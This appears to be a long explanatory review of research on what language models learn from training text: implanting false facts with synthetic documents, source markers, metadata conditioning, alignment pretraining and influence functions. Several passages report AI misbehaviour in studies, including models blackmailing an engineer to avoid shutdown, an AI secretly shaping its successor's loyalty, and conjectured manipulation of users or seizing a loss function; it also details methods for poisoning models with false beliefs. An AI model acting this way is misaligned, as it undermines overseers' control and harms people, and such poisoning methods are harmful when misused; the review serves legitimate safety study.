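| Balesni and colleagues, one familiar fact | New | Pretraining | About 20% correct |
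| Greenblatt, Gemini 3 Pro | Pretraining | Pretraining | 60% correct |

Only the experiments with new facts can rule out that the combined answer had already appeared in a model's training data. Odd pairings, such as Tesla's age with an atomic number, make that unlikely, and Gemini's score on three-step questions would be hard to reach by recalling memorized answers. But the facts Gemini combined had appeared in pretraining many times, in many wordings and probably in both directions, so the 60% is a poor guide to how well it would combine two definitions that appeared only in its fine-tuning data.

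## False facts taught by synthetic documents

In synthetic document fine-tuning, a developer has one language model write thousands of articles, reports and textbook passages that all take a new fact as true, then fine-tunes another model on them. This can give the new fact some of the advantages of a fact learned in pretraining. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues used the method to teach models false facts, because control over what a model believes could be useful for AI safety. False facts are also a harder test than aliases, since the model has often learned something different in pretraining.

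Belief depth, as the researchers use the term, requires a model to internalise a statement, keep to it when someone disputes it, and represent it internally the way it represents true statements.

### From one claim to 40,000 documents

The researchers chose 24 false facts and grouped them by plausibility. The knowledge cutoff is the date at which a model's pretraining data ends.

| Group | Facts | Example | What it contradicts |
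|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science or history |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
| Before the cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 | Reports of a recent event |
| After the cutoff | 5 | The Syrian government crushed an uprising in December 2024 | Nothing in the model's training data |

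The process for each fact started with several paragraphs describing a world in which the fact is true, including supporting evidence and consequences. A language model then generated types of document and ideas for each type, wrote the documents and revised them. For each fact, this produced 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or 20 million tokens, and cost about $80.

In the main experiments, the researchers taught Llama 3.3 70B one fact at a time. They mixed 40,000 ordinary web pages into the training data and started every synthetic document with a fixed marker, which the model read but was not trained to predict. Without these two measures, the model tended to bring up the fact where it didn't belong. For example, a model trained on false claims about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, might mention it when someone asked about careers in health policy. The measures made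 such mentions much rarer without greatly weakening the model's belief in the fact.

### Baking cakes at 450°F

One of the egregious false facts is that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F for cakes, instead of the usual 350°F. The researchers compared three ways of teaching it: training on synthetic documents, a system prompt, and AlphaEdit. For the system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of a conversation, they used the most effective of 20 that Claude had written. AlphaEdit finds a layer that stores a fact and directly edits that layer's weights so that the model's representation of a subject leads to a new object, such as 450°F.

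The researchers first gave the model tasks in which the temperature matters, without mentioning the false claim. One task was to write code for a smart oven. Others were questions about heat safety in commercial bakeries and the cost of maintaining bakery equipment, which depends on how long ovens last at the temperature bakers use. The researchers used a second language model to judge whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one, and discarded ambiguous answers.

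They then tested whether the model would keep the belief when challenged. They told it that its recent training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense and first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text written as if the false fact were true, and had Claude argue against the fact over four turns of conversation. The table summarises the results across all 24 facts.

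| Test | Synthetic documents | System prompt | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the fact in tasks, consequences and estimates | Usually, but less often for egregious facts | Usually, but less often for egregious facts | Rarely |
| Keeping to it when told to reason from first principles | Nearly as often as without the instruction | Much less often | Rarely |
| Missing the error in a text that assumes it | Usually, except for the least plausible facts | Less often | Rarely |
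| Keeping to it in a debate | Usually, except for some egregious facts | Often gave it up | Rarely |

The Kansas fact shows the difference between the first two methods. Kansas voters rejected the amendment, but a prompted model first answered that it had passed by 52% to 48%. When asked what was false in that answer, it correctly gave the vote against as 59%, so the true result was still available to it despite the prompt. A model trained on documents defended the false result throughout the debate and made up explanations for the details Claude questioned.

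AlphaEdit may have failed partly because the facts did not suit a method that edits short associations between a subject and an object. The researchers had to split each description into single-sentence claims. If a claim was too short, the model could not connect it with the others, and if it was too long, the representation used for the edit also contained information about the surrounding words. Adding edits with different wordings did not consistently help.

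The results on tasks and consequences are impressive, but they do not strictly test out-of-context reasoning, because the model could write down the false temperature first and then work from it. It may also have read some of the consequences in training. The original description already included implications of the claim, and a few of the 40,000 documents about baking at 450°F could well have discussed oven maintenance.

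Longer reasoning made little difference to whether models kept the false beliefs. The researchers repeated the experiment on six facts with Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, and varied the length of its reasoning up to about 1,200 tokens. Models switched between the true and false answers during their reasoning in at most 10% of cases. In one answer, Qwen described 350°F as common advice but still gave the false figure, 450°F. The researchers suggest that current training may not reward models for questioning what they have learned. If so, a model trained to question what it has learned might give up these beliefs more easily.

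### Whether the model represents the fact as true

A model could learn to talk as if a claim were true while still representing it as false. To check, the researchers trained a linear probe on Llama's activations to distinguish true from false statements about unrelated subjects. After Llama was trained on synthetic documents, the probe usually classified the false version of a fact as true and the original as false, except for the most egregious claims. But the probe gave similar results for prompted models, which often abandoned the claim under pressure, so passing this test is weak evidence of a lasting belief.

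In a second, stricter test, the researchers used synthetic documents to teach a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, 20 false facts and 20 true ones. They also included 20 facts that they had not taught it. They trained probes to distinguish true from false statements about 59 of these 60 subjects, then tested the probes on the remaining subject. Since the true facts also came from synthetic documents, a probe could not succeed just by detecting that the model had learned something recently or from machine-written text.

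These probes classified most of the false facts as false. They failed on all the events after the knowledge cutoff and on three of the five before it, so for the most plausible claims, a linear probe couldn't distinguish the model's false beliefs from its knowledge.

A successful probe also does not prove that the model disbelieves a claim. The researchers found that one probe relied partly on whether something seemed normal or surprising. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise much more often than ordinary web text did, so the probe may have detected their writing style.

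### Facts that contradict too much

Synthetic documents are least effective at teaching claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained on documents stating an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The model evidently retained its original knowledge, and the version it used depended on the question.

The researchers could partly predict such failures before training. They gave the unmodified model multiple-choice questions with one true and one false option, and recorded the log-probability it assigned to the false one. On most tests, this log-probability accounted for about 60% of the variation in belief after training across the 24 facts. The model's ratings of each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 were a weaker predictor.

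Part of this relationship does not come from the documents. For events after the cutoff, the unmodified model already tended to favour the false version, because the researchers had picked surprising real events and the false versions often said the events never happened. Such a false version would score highly before and after training even if the documents had no effect. Predicting the *change* in belief would be a better test of whether log-probability indicates how easily a model learns a claim.

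### What the documents need

The researchers started with a poor set of documents to find out which features matter. Some documents contradicted the description, some only hinted at the claim, and some still contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Belief rose substantially when Claude removed the contradictions or made the documents state the claim more directly. Making them more realistic helped much less. When asked, the unmodified Llama rated the documents on most of the facts as obviously synthetic, but it still learned from them.

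The researchers also varied the number of different prompts they used to generate the documents, while keeping the total at 40,000 documents. At one extreme, every document was a paraphrase of the same description. Greater diversity hardly affected answers to direct questions, but it greatly improved results on the tests of consequences and estimates. O'Neill and colleagues similarly found that varied examples helped a model use a fact about their invented metal that it could already recite. In both cases, variety may help the model connect the fact to other knowledge, or it may only make the training text more likely to include the tested consequence.

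Models usually began to believe the false claims after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens. By 10,000 documents, they usually gave the false answer to direct questions about the more plausible claims, while belief in the egregious ones continued to rise. Variety in the documents also mattered more for the egregious claims. Belief that programmers commonly use an "ignore below" comment to make reviewers skip code was 80% after training on 40,000 different documents, but 50% after the same amount of training on 2,000 repeated documents. Repetition reduced belief in the more plausible claims only slightly.

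An alias definition, by contrast, is a single line that the model trains on about ten times. Much of the difference is probably because an alias has no earlier meaning to displace, and because success in the alias experiment requires only a modest rise in accuracy, not a belief that survives a debate.

Conversations can also teach a model a false fact. The researchers generated conversations in which an assistant's replies took the false fact as true, such as advice on a baking course that recommended 450°F. These worked about as well as documents when the model was trained to predict both the user's messages and the assistant's replies. They worked less well when it was trained to predict only the replies, which is how developers usually train chat models. Text that only explained the claim, without the form of an article or report, was also less effective than documents with the same total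 number of tokens.

Larger models were no more resistant to false facts. Across three families of open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, belief stayed level or rose with size. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, which the researchers trained on conversations, showed the same trend, and the largest believed the false facts most strongly.

### Famous, invented and missing authorities

Tags change how much a model learns from a definition, but the sources named in synthetic documents made no clear difference to the model's belief in their claims. The researchers tested this by having Claude rewrite their finished documents in three ways, changing as little else as possible. One version attributed the claims to well-known, credible people and institutions, another used believable invented names, and the third removed all names and affiliations.

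In a fourth version, Claude replaced technical terms with everyday language. This weakened belief somewhat on certain tests, especially one in which the model chooses the more likely of a true and a false description. The descriptions in that test are highly technical, so the false one may have been less familiar to a model trained on plain language. The rewriting also made the documents more generic, so it is unclear whether the loss of authority or these other changes weakened the belief.

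The result for names need not contradict the alias experiment, where the tags perfectly predicted which definitions would be useful. Their effect disappeared when they no longer did. In the synthetic documents, all the sources made the same claim, so nothing in the fine-tuning data showed that a famous institution was more accurate than an invented one. Any tendency to learn more from one than from the other would therefore have had to come from pretraining. By contrast, the fine-tuning data in Berglund and colleagues' experiment with two invented news outlets did show which outlet was more accurate.

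The design may also have hidden a real effect of the source's reputation. Each model trained on only one version of the documents, so respected and obscure sources never competed within the same model. And 40,000 documents is several times the number needed for a model to start believing a plausible claim. If a famous name makes each document slightly more effective, the difference might show after 2,000 documents but not after 40,000, when belief is close to its maximum with or without the name.

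Combining the two designs could settle the question. In the first stage, a model would train on documents from two invented institutions, only one of which made claims that agreed with the rest of the data. In the second stage, both institutions would make equally plausible false claims about new subjects, in only a few thousand documents each. If the model believed the first institution more, the tag effect would extend to ordinary prose, and the missing track record would be a good explanation for the earlier result. If it believed both equally, the effect might depend on short, fixed strings. Running only the second stage with real institutions would show how much a model already favors some institutions after pretraining.

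### Sources in the prompt

Models learn in pretraining which sources people consider credible. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that when documents in the prompt conflict, models consistently prefer the sources with a better reputation. But models that can rank sources by credibility do not always use that ranking. In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) gave models invented facts in the style of particular websites, from Encyclopaedia Britannica to 4chan and a fan fiction site, and told them to ignore untrustworthy sources.

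When a reliable and an unreliable document disagreed, the models did fairly well, especially those that reasoned before answering. When the only relevant document was unreliable, every model repeated its information more than 35% of the time, and most did so nearly always, when they should have declined to answer. Yet all of them could identify the better sources when asked directly.

The credibility test with synthetic documents resembles the harder of these two situations, because no document in the fine-tuning data gave a competing answer. The documents conflicted only with what the model had learned in pretraining. If models often fail to discount a lone unreliable source in their prompt, their failure to do so in training is less surprising. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

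### Documents that admit to being false

A more direct way to reduce a document's credibility is to label it as false. *Believe It or Not* tested this by adding a sentence at the top of every document, stating that the document was synthetic and meant to make a language model believe something false. A longer version also identified which parts were untrue. Both labels weakened belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on belief in the other false claims. Training the model beforehand on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post about synthetic document fine-tuning made no difference.

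One kind of label did work, a system prompt that described the facts as false and told the assistant to pretend they were true. The researchers trained a model on conversations with this prompt, and when they later removed it, the model did not believe the claims. They suggest that training changed how the model plays a role without changing its ordinary answers. This is plausible but untested. The same kind of instruction was only partly effective at the top of a document.

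In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) found more generally that models fine-tuned on documents that flag a claim as false come to believe it. One such claim was that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. According to a news report on the work, *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, belief persisted even when the documents came from a debunked conspiracy website. This fits the result for famous and invented names. Specific corrections, such as "Actually, Noah Lyles won the 100m gold", reduced belief more, but the average belief rate across six claims was still 39.9%.

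Some information about a document's source may still make a model less likely to believe it. *gabeorosan's shortform*, on the online forum LessWrong, reports small, informal experiments in which a plain statement that a document was false had little effect on the model's belief. Belief fell significantly when the text attributed the document to a known fiction author or quoted a credible expert who rejected the claim. The suggested reason is that pretraining data contains many such attributions, while a bare denial in front of a long, confident article is unusual. If that is right, the effect comes from what the model learned about source credibility in pretraining, but this needs a larger test.

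Retracted scientific papers are a natural example because a journal often leaves the paper online and adds only a short notice. In an online discussion of *Negation Neglect*, one of the researchers described rough early tests in which a model repeated a retracted paper's conclusions when asked about the subject, but could say that the paper had been retracted when asked about the study itself. They did not pursue this, partly because the training data may also include copies without the notice.

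### Marking useful documents in pretraining

The best evidence that a marker can affect how much a model learns from longer text comes from pretraining. In a 2024 part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li measured how much factual information a model can store. Using invented biographies, they found that models stored about 2 bits per weight after training on each fact 1,000 times, and about 1 bit per weight after 100 times.

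The researchers then made useful biographies only an eighth of the training text. The rest was junk biographies drawn from 100 million other people, so the model would rarely see the same person twice. The model still trained on every useful fact 100 times, but its capacity for those facts fell by a factor of up to 20. A 20-fold drop would reduce the capacity of a model with 100 million weights from roughly 100 million bits to 5 million.

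Adding a special token to the start of every useful biography, with no explanation of its meaning, reduced the loss in stored knowledge to a factor of 2. After 300 exposures to each useful fact, the model trained with the token stored as much as a model trained without junk stored after 100. Marking the junk instead also worked, so the model needed only a way to distinguish the two kinds of text.

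As in the alias experiment, the marker is useful because it predicts something about the rest of the training data, in this case whether a fact will recur. Storing a useful fact helps the model predict the next biography of the same person, while storing a junk fact almost never helps. The marker doesn't predict whether a fact is true, so a false claim that appeared 100 times would benefit from it as much as a true one. When the junk described only 1,000 people whose details recurred constantly, it did no harm even without a marker.

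Allen-Zhu and Li calculated capacity from how well the model predicted the biographies, so the result does not show that the marker improves answers to questions asked without it. They still recommend putting a website's name, such as wikipedia.org, at the start of each document in real pretraining data.

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tried this with real web pages. For the first 90% of training, they put the website's name before each document but did not train the model to predict it. For the last 10%, they trained the model on documents alone. The table shows the average score on ten standard tests for models with 1.6 billion weights, each trained on 160 billion tokens.

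| Text in front of each document | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 55.7 |
| Website name | 56.7 |
| Full web address | 56.8 |
| Only the ending, such as "org" | 56.2 |
| A random string for each website | 56.7 |
| A short machine-written topic | 56.6 |
| Website name throughout, with no final phase | 50.3 |

An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7, so the website names reduced the data needed by a third. Random strings worked just as well as the names, so neither the benefit nor the tag effect depends on the markers having a familiar meaning.

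These results are inconclusive about trust. Each score comes from a single training run, and the gain was uneven. Scores rose by 5.2 points on a test of elementary science but by only 0.2 on MMLU, the broad test of knowledge, and fell on three of the ten tests. Gao and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The model may learn to prioritise useful sources, which would resemble the tag effect, or it may organise what it learns by source without ranking the sources. The tests measure general ability, so they cannot distinguish between these explanations.

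The model did learn to associate particular websites with different kinds of text. When the researchers put the name of a trivia site in front of common-sense questions, the model scored 60.9%, compared with 53.6% with 4chan's name and 54.7% with neither. But here the source was in the prompt, so the model could use it to predict what kind of answer should follow, as it could when the alias definitions and their tags were in its context.

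### Markers that do not help

*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that putting web addresses in front of documents improved pretraining, while quality scores and labels for topic and format brought no noticeable improvement. A model trained with web addresses on 60 billion tokens matched an ordinary one trained on 100 billion. If models learned to trust good sources, quality scores should have been especially useful, so the result favours the explanation that the model organises text by source. It does so only weakly, because a model could in principle infer much of a document's quality from the text itself.

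The marker's specificity seems to matter more. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that only fine-grained information speeds up pretraining, and that combining two helpful kinds brings no additional benefit in the end. The first finding would explain why Gao and colleagues' short topics, written separately for each document, worked while broad topic labels did not, and why "org" helped less than a website's full name.

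Training with markers can also hurt a model's performance when later prompts lack them. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) trained models on documents generated from artificial grammars, with controlled hidden properties. Markers improved performance on tasks with long prompts but not on those with short ones. A model that always sees a marker during training gets less practice at working out what kind of text it is reading, and a short prompt contains few other clues. This could explain why Gao and colleagues' model fell to 50.3 without a final phase of unmarked documents. It is also a problem for using markers to teach facts, because a question such as "What did xyz do?" is short and has no marker.

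## Predicting what unlabelled text will teach

Most training text has no tags or accompanying questions, so anyone predicting what a model will learn from it has to judge the text itself. Training loss is a poor guide. In the alias experiment, the model learned to reproduce definitions with either tag about equally well, yet definitions with one tag changed its answers more. Krasheninnikov and colleagues see a safety problem in this. A model may internalise text that looks broadly useful even when this doesn't improve its training performance, and a developer watching the loss curves wouldn't notice. Held-out questions would reveal the difference, but only if the developer thought of the right ones to ask.

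### What a model might pick up unnoticed

Krasheninnikov and colleagues are particularly concerned about web text that describes how developers train and test similar models. They argue that implicit meta-learning could plausibly lead a model to believe such facts and so acquire situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in. The chatbot experiments partly support this, since they showed that a model can sometimes act on a description it has only read. But they did not show that the model absorbed the descriptions because they looked useful, so the role of implicit meta-learning is conjecture.

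False claims can look useful too. A conspiracy theory that hundreds of websites repeat and elaborate may agree with much of the training data, as definitions with the reliable tag did. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that such material might poison a model, accidentally or deliberately, and that a model might learn widespread prejudices in the same way, but they tested neither possibility. Other experiments have shown that thousands of synthetic documents can teach a model a false claim, but none of them first established a source as reliable.

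Their most speculative example is that a model might start to follow a principle of reasoning because it has read texts that describe it. They worry about functional decision theory, which encourages an agent to cooperate with other agents that reason in a similar way. A language model's training rewards it only for predicting the next token, so it has no obvious reason to give up accuracy now for a benefit later. If it adopted functional decision theory, it might do so anyway, to cooperate with future copies of itself. A recommendation system that reasoned this way might manipulate its users to make their later choices easier to predict, and an arbitrarily capable system might seize control of its own loss function. All of this is conjecture. The model would have to apply the theory to its own behaviour, and models are much worse at acting on a description than at reciting it.

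### Text about how AI systems behave

Real training data contains a lot of text about AI, from science fiction to safety research. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text affects how a model behaves when told that it is an AI assistant. They cite out-of-context learning as the likely mechanism.

The researchers compared four models with 6.9 billion weights. Each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then went through a phase called midtraining on 50 billion tokens of longer and better documents. One model used this text unchanged. For another, the researchers used a blocklist to remove documents that discussed AI or portrayed intelligent non-human characters negatively. The blocklist flagged about 9% of the pretraining data, and they repeated other documents to fill the gap. The last two models trained on the unchanged text plus synthetic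 documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems face high-stakes decisions. The AI systems behave badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

The test had 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, meaning contrary to what the AI's developers intend. In one scenario, the AI is designing its successor and can secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. The researchers based 2,671 of the scenarios on articles and similar sources, and wrote about 2,800 documents of each kind for each of these scenarios. They based the rest on textbooks and wrote no documents for them. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

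| Training text | Scenarios with matching documents | Scenarios without |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| With documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| With documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The last column is the better guide to what a body of text will teach, because there the model had not read thousands of documents about almost the same situation. The fall from 40% to 6% shows that the good examples had a large effect even in new scenarios.

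The bad examples are harder to explain. A model that chose at random would score 50%, so thousands of documents per scenario about AI systems choosing the misaligned action left the model with almost no preference. A forecast based only on the number of documents would have been far higher. The six-point rise may not be reliable, because the researchers trained one model per condition and their error bars reflect only changes in the prompt's wording and layout.

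A forecast also has to account for later training. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned all four models on the same conversations and pairs of better and worse answers. With a prompt that asked for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the unchanged model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model that had read about well-behaved AI. But the model that had read about badly behaved AI now did better than the unchanged one. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. When they added documents about badly behaved AI only late in training, some of the harm persisted.

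Fewer good examples can work almost as well if they are added late. Adding 500 million tokens of them at the end of base training led to a rate of 15.2% after fine-tuning, close to the 13.2% from about ten times as many tokens spread throughout. Average scores on seven ability tests fell slightly, by 2 to 4 points, in the models trained on good examples. The good examples also did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave more widely.

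*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gave more capable models from Anthropic a harder test of behaviour than choosing between two written options. The models acted as agents in fictional dilemmas where they could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers suspected that Claude Sonnet 4 did such things because its safety training consisted mostly of ordinary chats, so in an unfamiliar situation it fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AI characters. Consistent with this, it misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

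Researchers trained a base model on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's account of its intentions for Claude's values and behaviour. They also trained it on fictional stories about AI systems that behave well, and then on some general chat data. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories did not target blackmail. The advantage from the constitution documents persisted through reinforcement learning.

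It is unclear which feature of the stories matters. Many of them portrayed good mental health, such as handling criticism calmly, but the researchers acknowledge that any stories about kind and ethical AI might work. In the simplest comparison, the baseline model was not trained on the stories. Training another model on the same amount of unrelated fiction would show how much of the improvement came from the stories' content.

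Other experiments in *Teaching Claude Why* used conversations instead of documents. Their results suggest that similarity between the training data and the test is a poor predictor of success. The table shows the average rate of misbehaviour across three dilemmas.

| Training conversations | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| The assistant resists a temptation much like those in the test | 30 million | 15% |
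| The same, with more reasoning about its values | 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more conversations | 85 million | About 1% |
| The assistant advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice data was the least like the test, but it did as well as a dataset 28 times as large about the assistant's own temptations. It also did best overall on a broader audit of misbehaviour. The quality of the advice was essential. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote the replies to fit the constitution, the rate was 19%.

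### Learning about Claude without becoming Claude

A model could learn to recite the constitution but ignore it in practice. Kutasov and colleagues found that models that recalled the constitution better also gave better answers to open-ended questions and blackmailed less. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because the models had trained on different amounts of text, and more text could have improved all three scores independently.

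More worryingly, the models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, and this difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. The documents taught the models facts about a character called Claude, but to act on those facts, a model must also treat "Claude" as referring to itself. Anyone forecasting the effect of text about AI has to consider whether the model will make that connection, which may depend on the name in the prompt.

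Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), also at Anthropic, was less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This general judgement is compatible with the specific effects that Kutasov and colleagues measured. After training on dilemmas similar to the test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost stopped blackmailing, but it still misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Opus 4.5 did. Kutasov and colleagues also caution that their tests cover a finite set of failures. A fall from 65% to 19% on one test is good evidence that the documents changed something general, but it is a weak basis for predicting what the model will do in situations unlike any the researchers tried.

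### Filtering, adding and marking text

Developers can remove worrying documents before training, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest considering this for material that would help malicious actors and for descriptions of how developers test and monitor models. In *Alignment Pretraining*, the results indicate that removal can work, but adding good examples worked much better, and doing both was no better than adding alone. Tice and colleagues suggest that the filtered model had seen few examples of the kind of decision in the test, so it had learned neither the bad choice nor the reasons against it. They still think it is useful to filter out specific technical information, such as how developers monitor a model's written reasoning.

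Filtering can also fail because a model may be able to infer what the filter removed. No document stated that City 50337 was Paris, yet GPT-3.5 often worked it out from distances. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) describes a different failure, in fine-tuning examples whose answers came from another model, called the teacher. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers stopped the trained model from being confused about the date or resorting to blackmail, but removing those prompts did not. The remaining examples must have carried the behaviour, though the researchers could not identify which features were responsible. This applies mainly to text written by models, since web pages have no single teacher.

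Removing knowledge after training may be harder still. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity information and found that most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Anthropic has studied another approach, which confines such knowledge to separate modules that a developer can switch off.

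Adding text is the best-supported method so far. The evidence includes the results on stories and synthetic documents. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Anthropic, 2026) also reports that teaching models the content of their specification, a document that sets out how they should behave, improves how they generalise from later alignment training. However, the method also works for false and harmful content, so it could be misused. Tice and colleagues consider this risk modest, because bad examples had much less effect than good ones and there are simpler ways to make a model misbehave.

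The evidence for marking sources is weaker. The tags on definitions and the token on useful biographies worked when they predicted something about the rest of the training data. Labelling a document as false does little to stop a model from learning a plausible claim in it. A developer who can identify false documents should generally remove them rather than label them.

### Tracing an answer to its sources

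Sometimes a developer discovers a surprising answer only after training and wants to know which documents caused it. Influence functions estimate this without retraining the model. Suppose training has minimised the average loss over *N* documents, and we then give document *d* a small extra weight ε. If g_d is the gradient of the loss on that document, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, the model's weights θ move at the rate

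dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ g_d.

The loss on a question with gradient g_q therefore changes at the rate

dL_q/dε = −g_q · (H⁻¹ g_d).

A negative result means giving the document more weight makes the answer more probable. Setting ε to −1/*N* estimates the effect of removing the document.

Without H⁻¹, this would be the inner product that determines the effect of one gradient step. H⁻¹ accounts for the rest of the training data by allowing larger changes in directions that hardly affect the average loss. In the earlier example with two weights, the definition gradient (3, 4) and the question gradient (4, −3) had an inner product of zero. If the average loss curves four times as sharply along the second weight as along the first, H⁻¹ turns (3, 4) into (3, 1). The inner product becomes 4 × 3 − 3 × 1 = 9, so the document does support the answer.

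For a large model, H has too many entries to compute, so researchers approximate it. Grosse, Bae and colleagues did this for models with up to 52 billion weights in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). They found that a document's influence nearly disappeared when its key phrases appeared in the opposite order from the test, which fits the reversal curse.

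Influence functions are better suited to explaining an answer than to forecasting one, because the formula starts from a model that has already trained on the document. If a model answers "scientist" to a question about bgn, the formula might correctly identify the definition "bgn Darwin" as a cause. But the definition had more effect because of documents from the first stage, which never mention bgn. The formula could miss their contribution because it assumes training has reached a minimum and doesn't account for the order in which the model read the documents. A developer could instead compare gradients *before* training on a new document, as Krasheninnikov and colleagues did, but their averages over many definitions are far from enough to forecast the effect of a single document. Tice and colleagues leave tracing misaligned behaviour to pretraining documents for future work.

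### A forecast for one archive

Suppose a developer plans to fine-tune a pretrained model with 8 billion weights on the archive of Hallam Sound, an invented port. The archive contains 20,000 documents and no questions. After ten epochs, the developer will ask the model held-out questions, which it must answer immediately and without the documents. Each percentage below is a rough judgement, based on the experiments, of the chance that the model will answer most questions about a claim as if the claim were true.

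| Claim | How it appears in the archive | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Cranes at the port stop when the wind exceeds 60 km/h | 3,000 varied documents, including reports of days when work stopped | 90% |
| The main channel is 17 metres deep (it is really 15) | 3,000 varied newsletters, each with a warning that its figures are unreliable | 80% |
| The port's AI system, Tern, never releases a cargo list without customs approval | 500 varied documents, with no examples of Tern's replies | 50% |
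| Seawater freezes at a higher temperature than fresh water (false) | 300 copies of one leaflet | 10% |
| The harbour master studied in Bergen | Some documents name the harbour master, and others say where that person studied | 5% |
| KV-7 is the port's code for ammonia | One line in a glossary, "Ammonia: KV-7" | 5% |

Nearly every condition favours the model learning the crane rule, which is plausible, contradicts nothing the model knows, and appears in many wordings along with its consequences. The model should be able to repeat the wind limit and also say whether a ship can unload in a 70 km/h wind. The false channel depth has nearly the same advantages, and a general warning does little to reduce them. Stating the true depth beside every false one would lower the forecast for the false depth to perhaps 40%, and removing the newsletters would lower it much further.

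The forecast for Tern depends heavily on the question. The model will very probably be able to describe the rule. The 50% forecast is for following the rule when the prompt contains "You are Tern" and a user asks for a cargo list. Refusing such a request is a familiar kind of behaviour, which makes success more likely, but the archive has no examples of Tern doing it. If the prompt doesn't mention Tern, little would lead the model to apply the rule to itself, and 10% would be more reasonable.

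The claim about seawater contradicts basic knowledge, and repeating one leaflet adds no variety. Before training, the developer could check what probability the unmodified model assigns to the false version. If the model already tends toward that version, 10% is too low.

The glossary line is short and has the wrong word order for the question "What is KV-7?". Reversing the order would help a little. It would help much more if 200 safety reports discussed KV-7 and ammonia in different ways, which might raise the forecast to 80%. The model could then probably also use what it learned about ammonia in pretraining, especially if a linear probe can easily extract that knowledge from its activations.

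The question about the harbour master requires the model to combine two new facts from separate documents, which the models in earlier experiments could hardly do. The model would be more likely to succeed if one document contained both facts. The 5% forecast for this question is also the one most likely to become outdated. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so 5% may be too low for the strongest current models.
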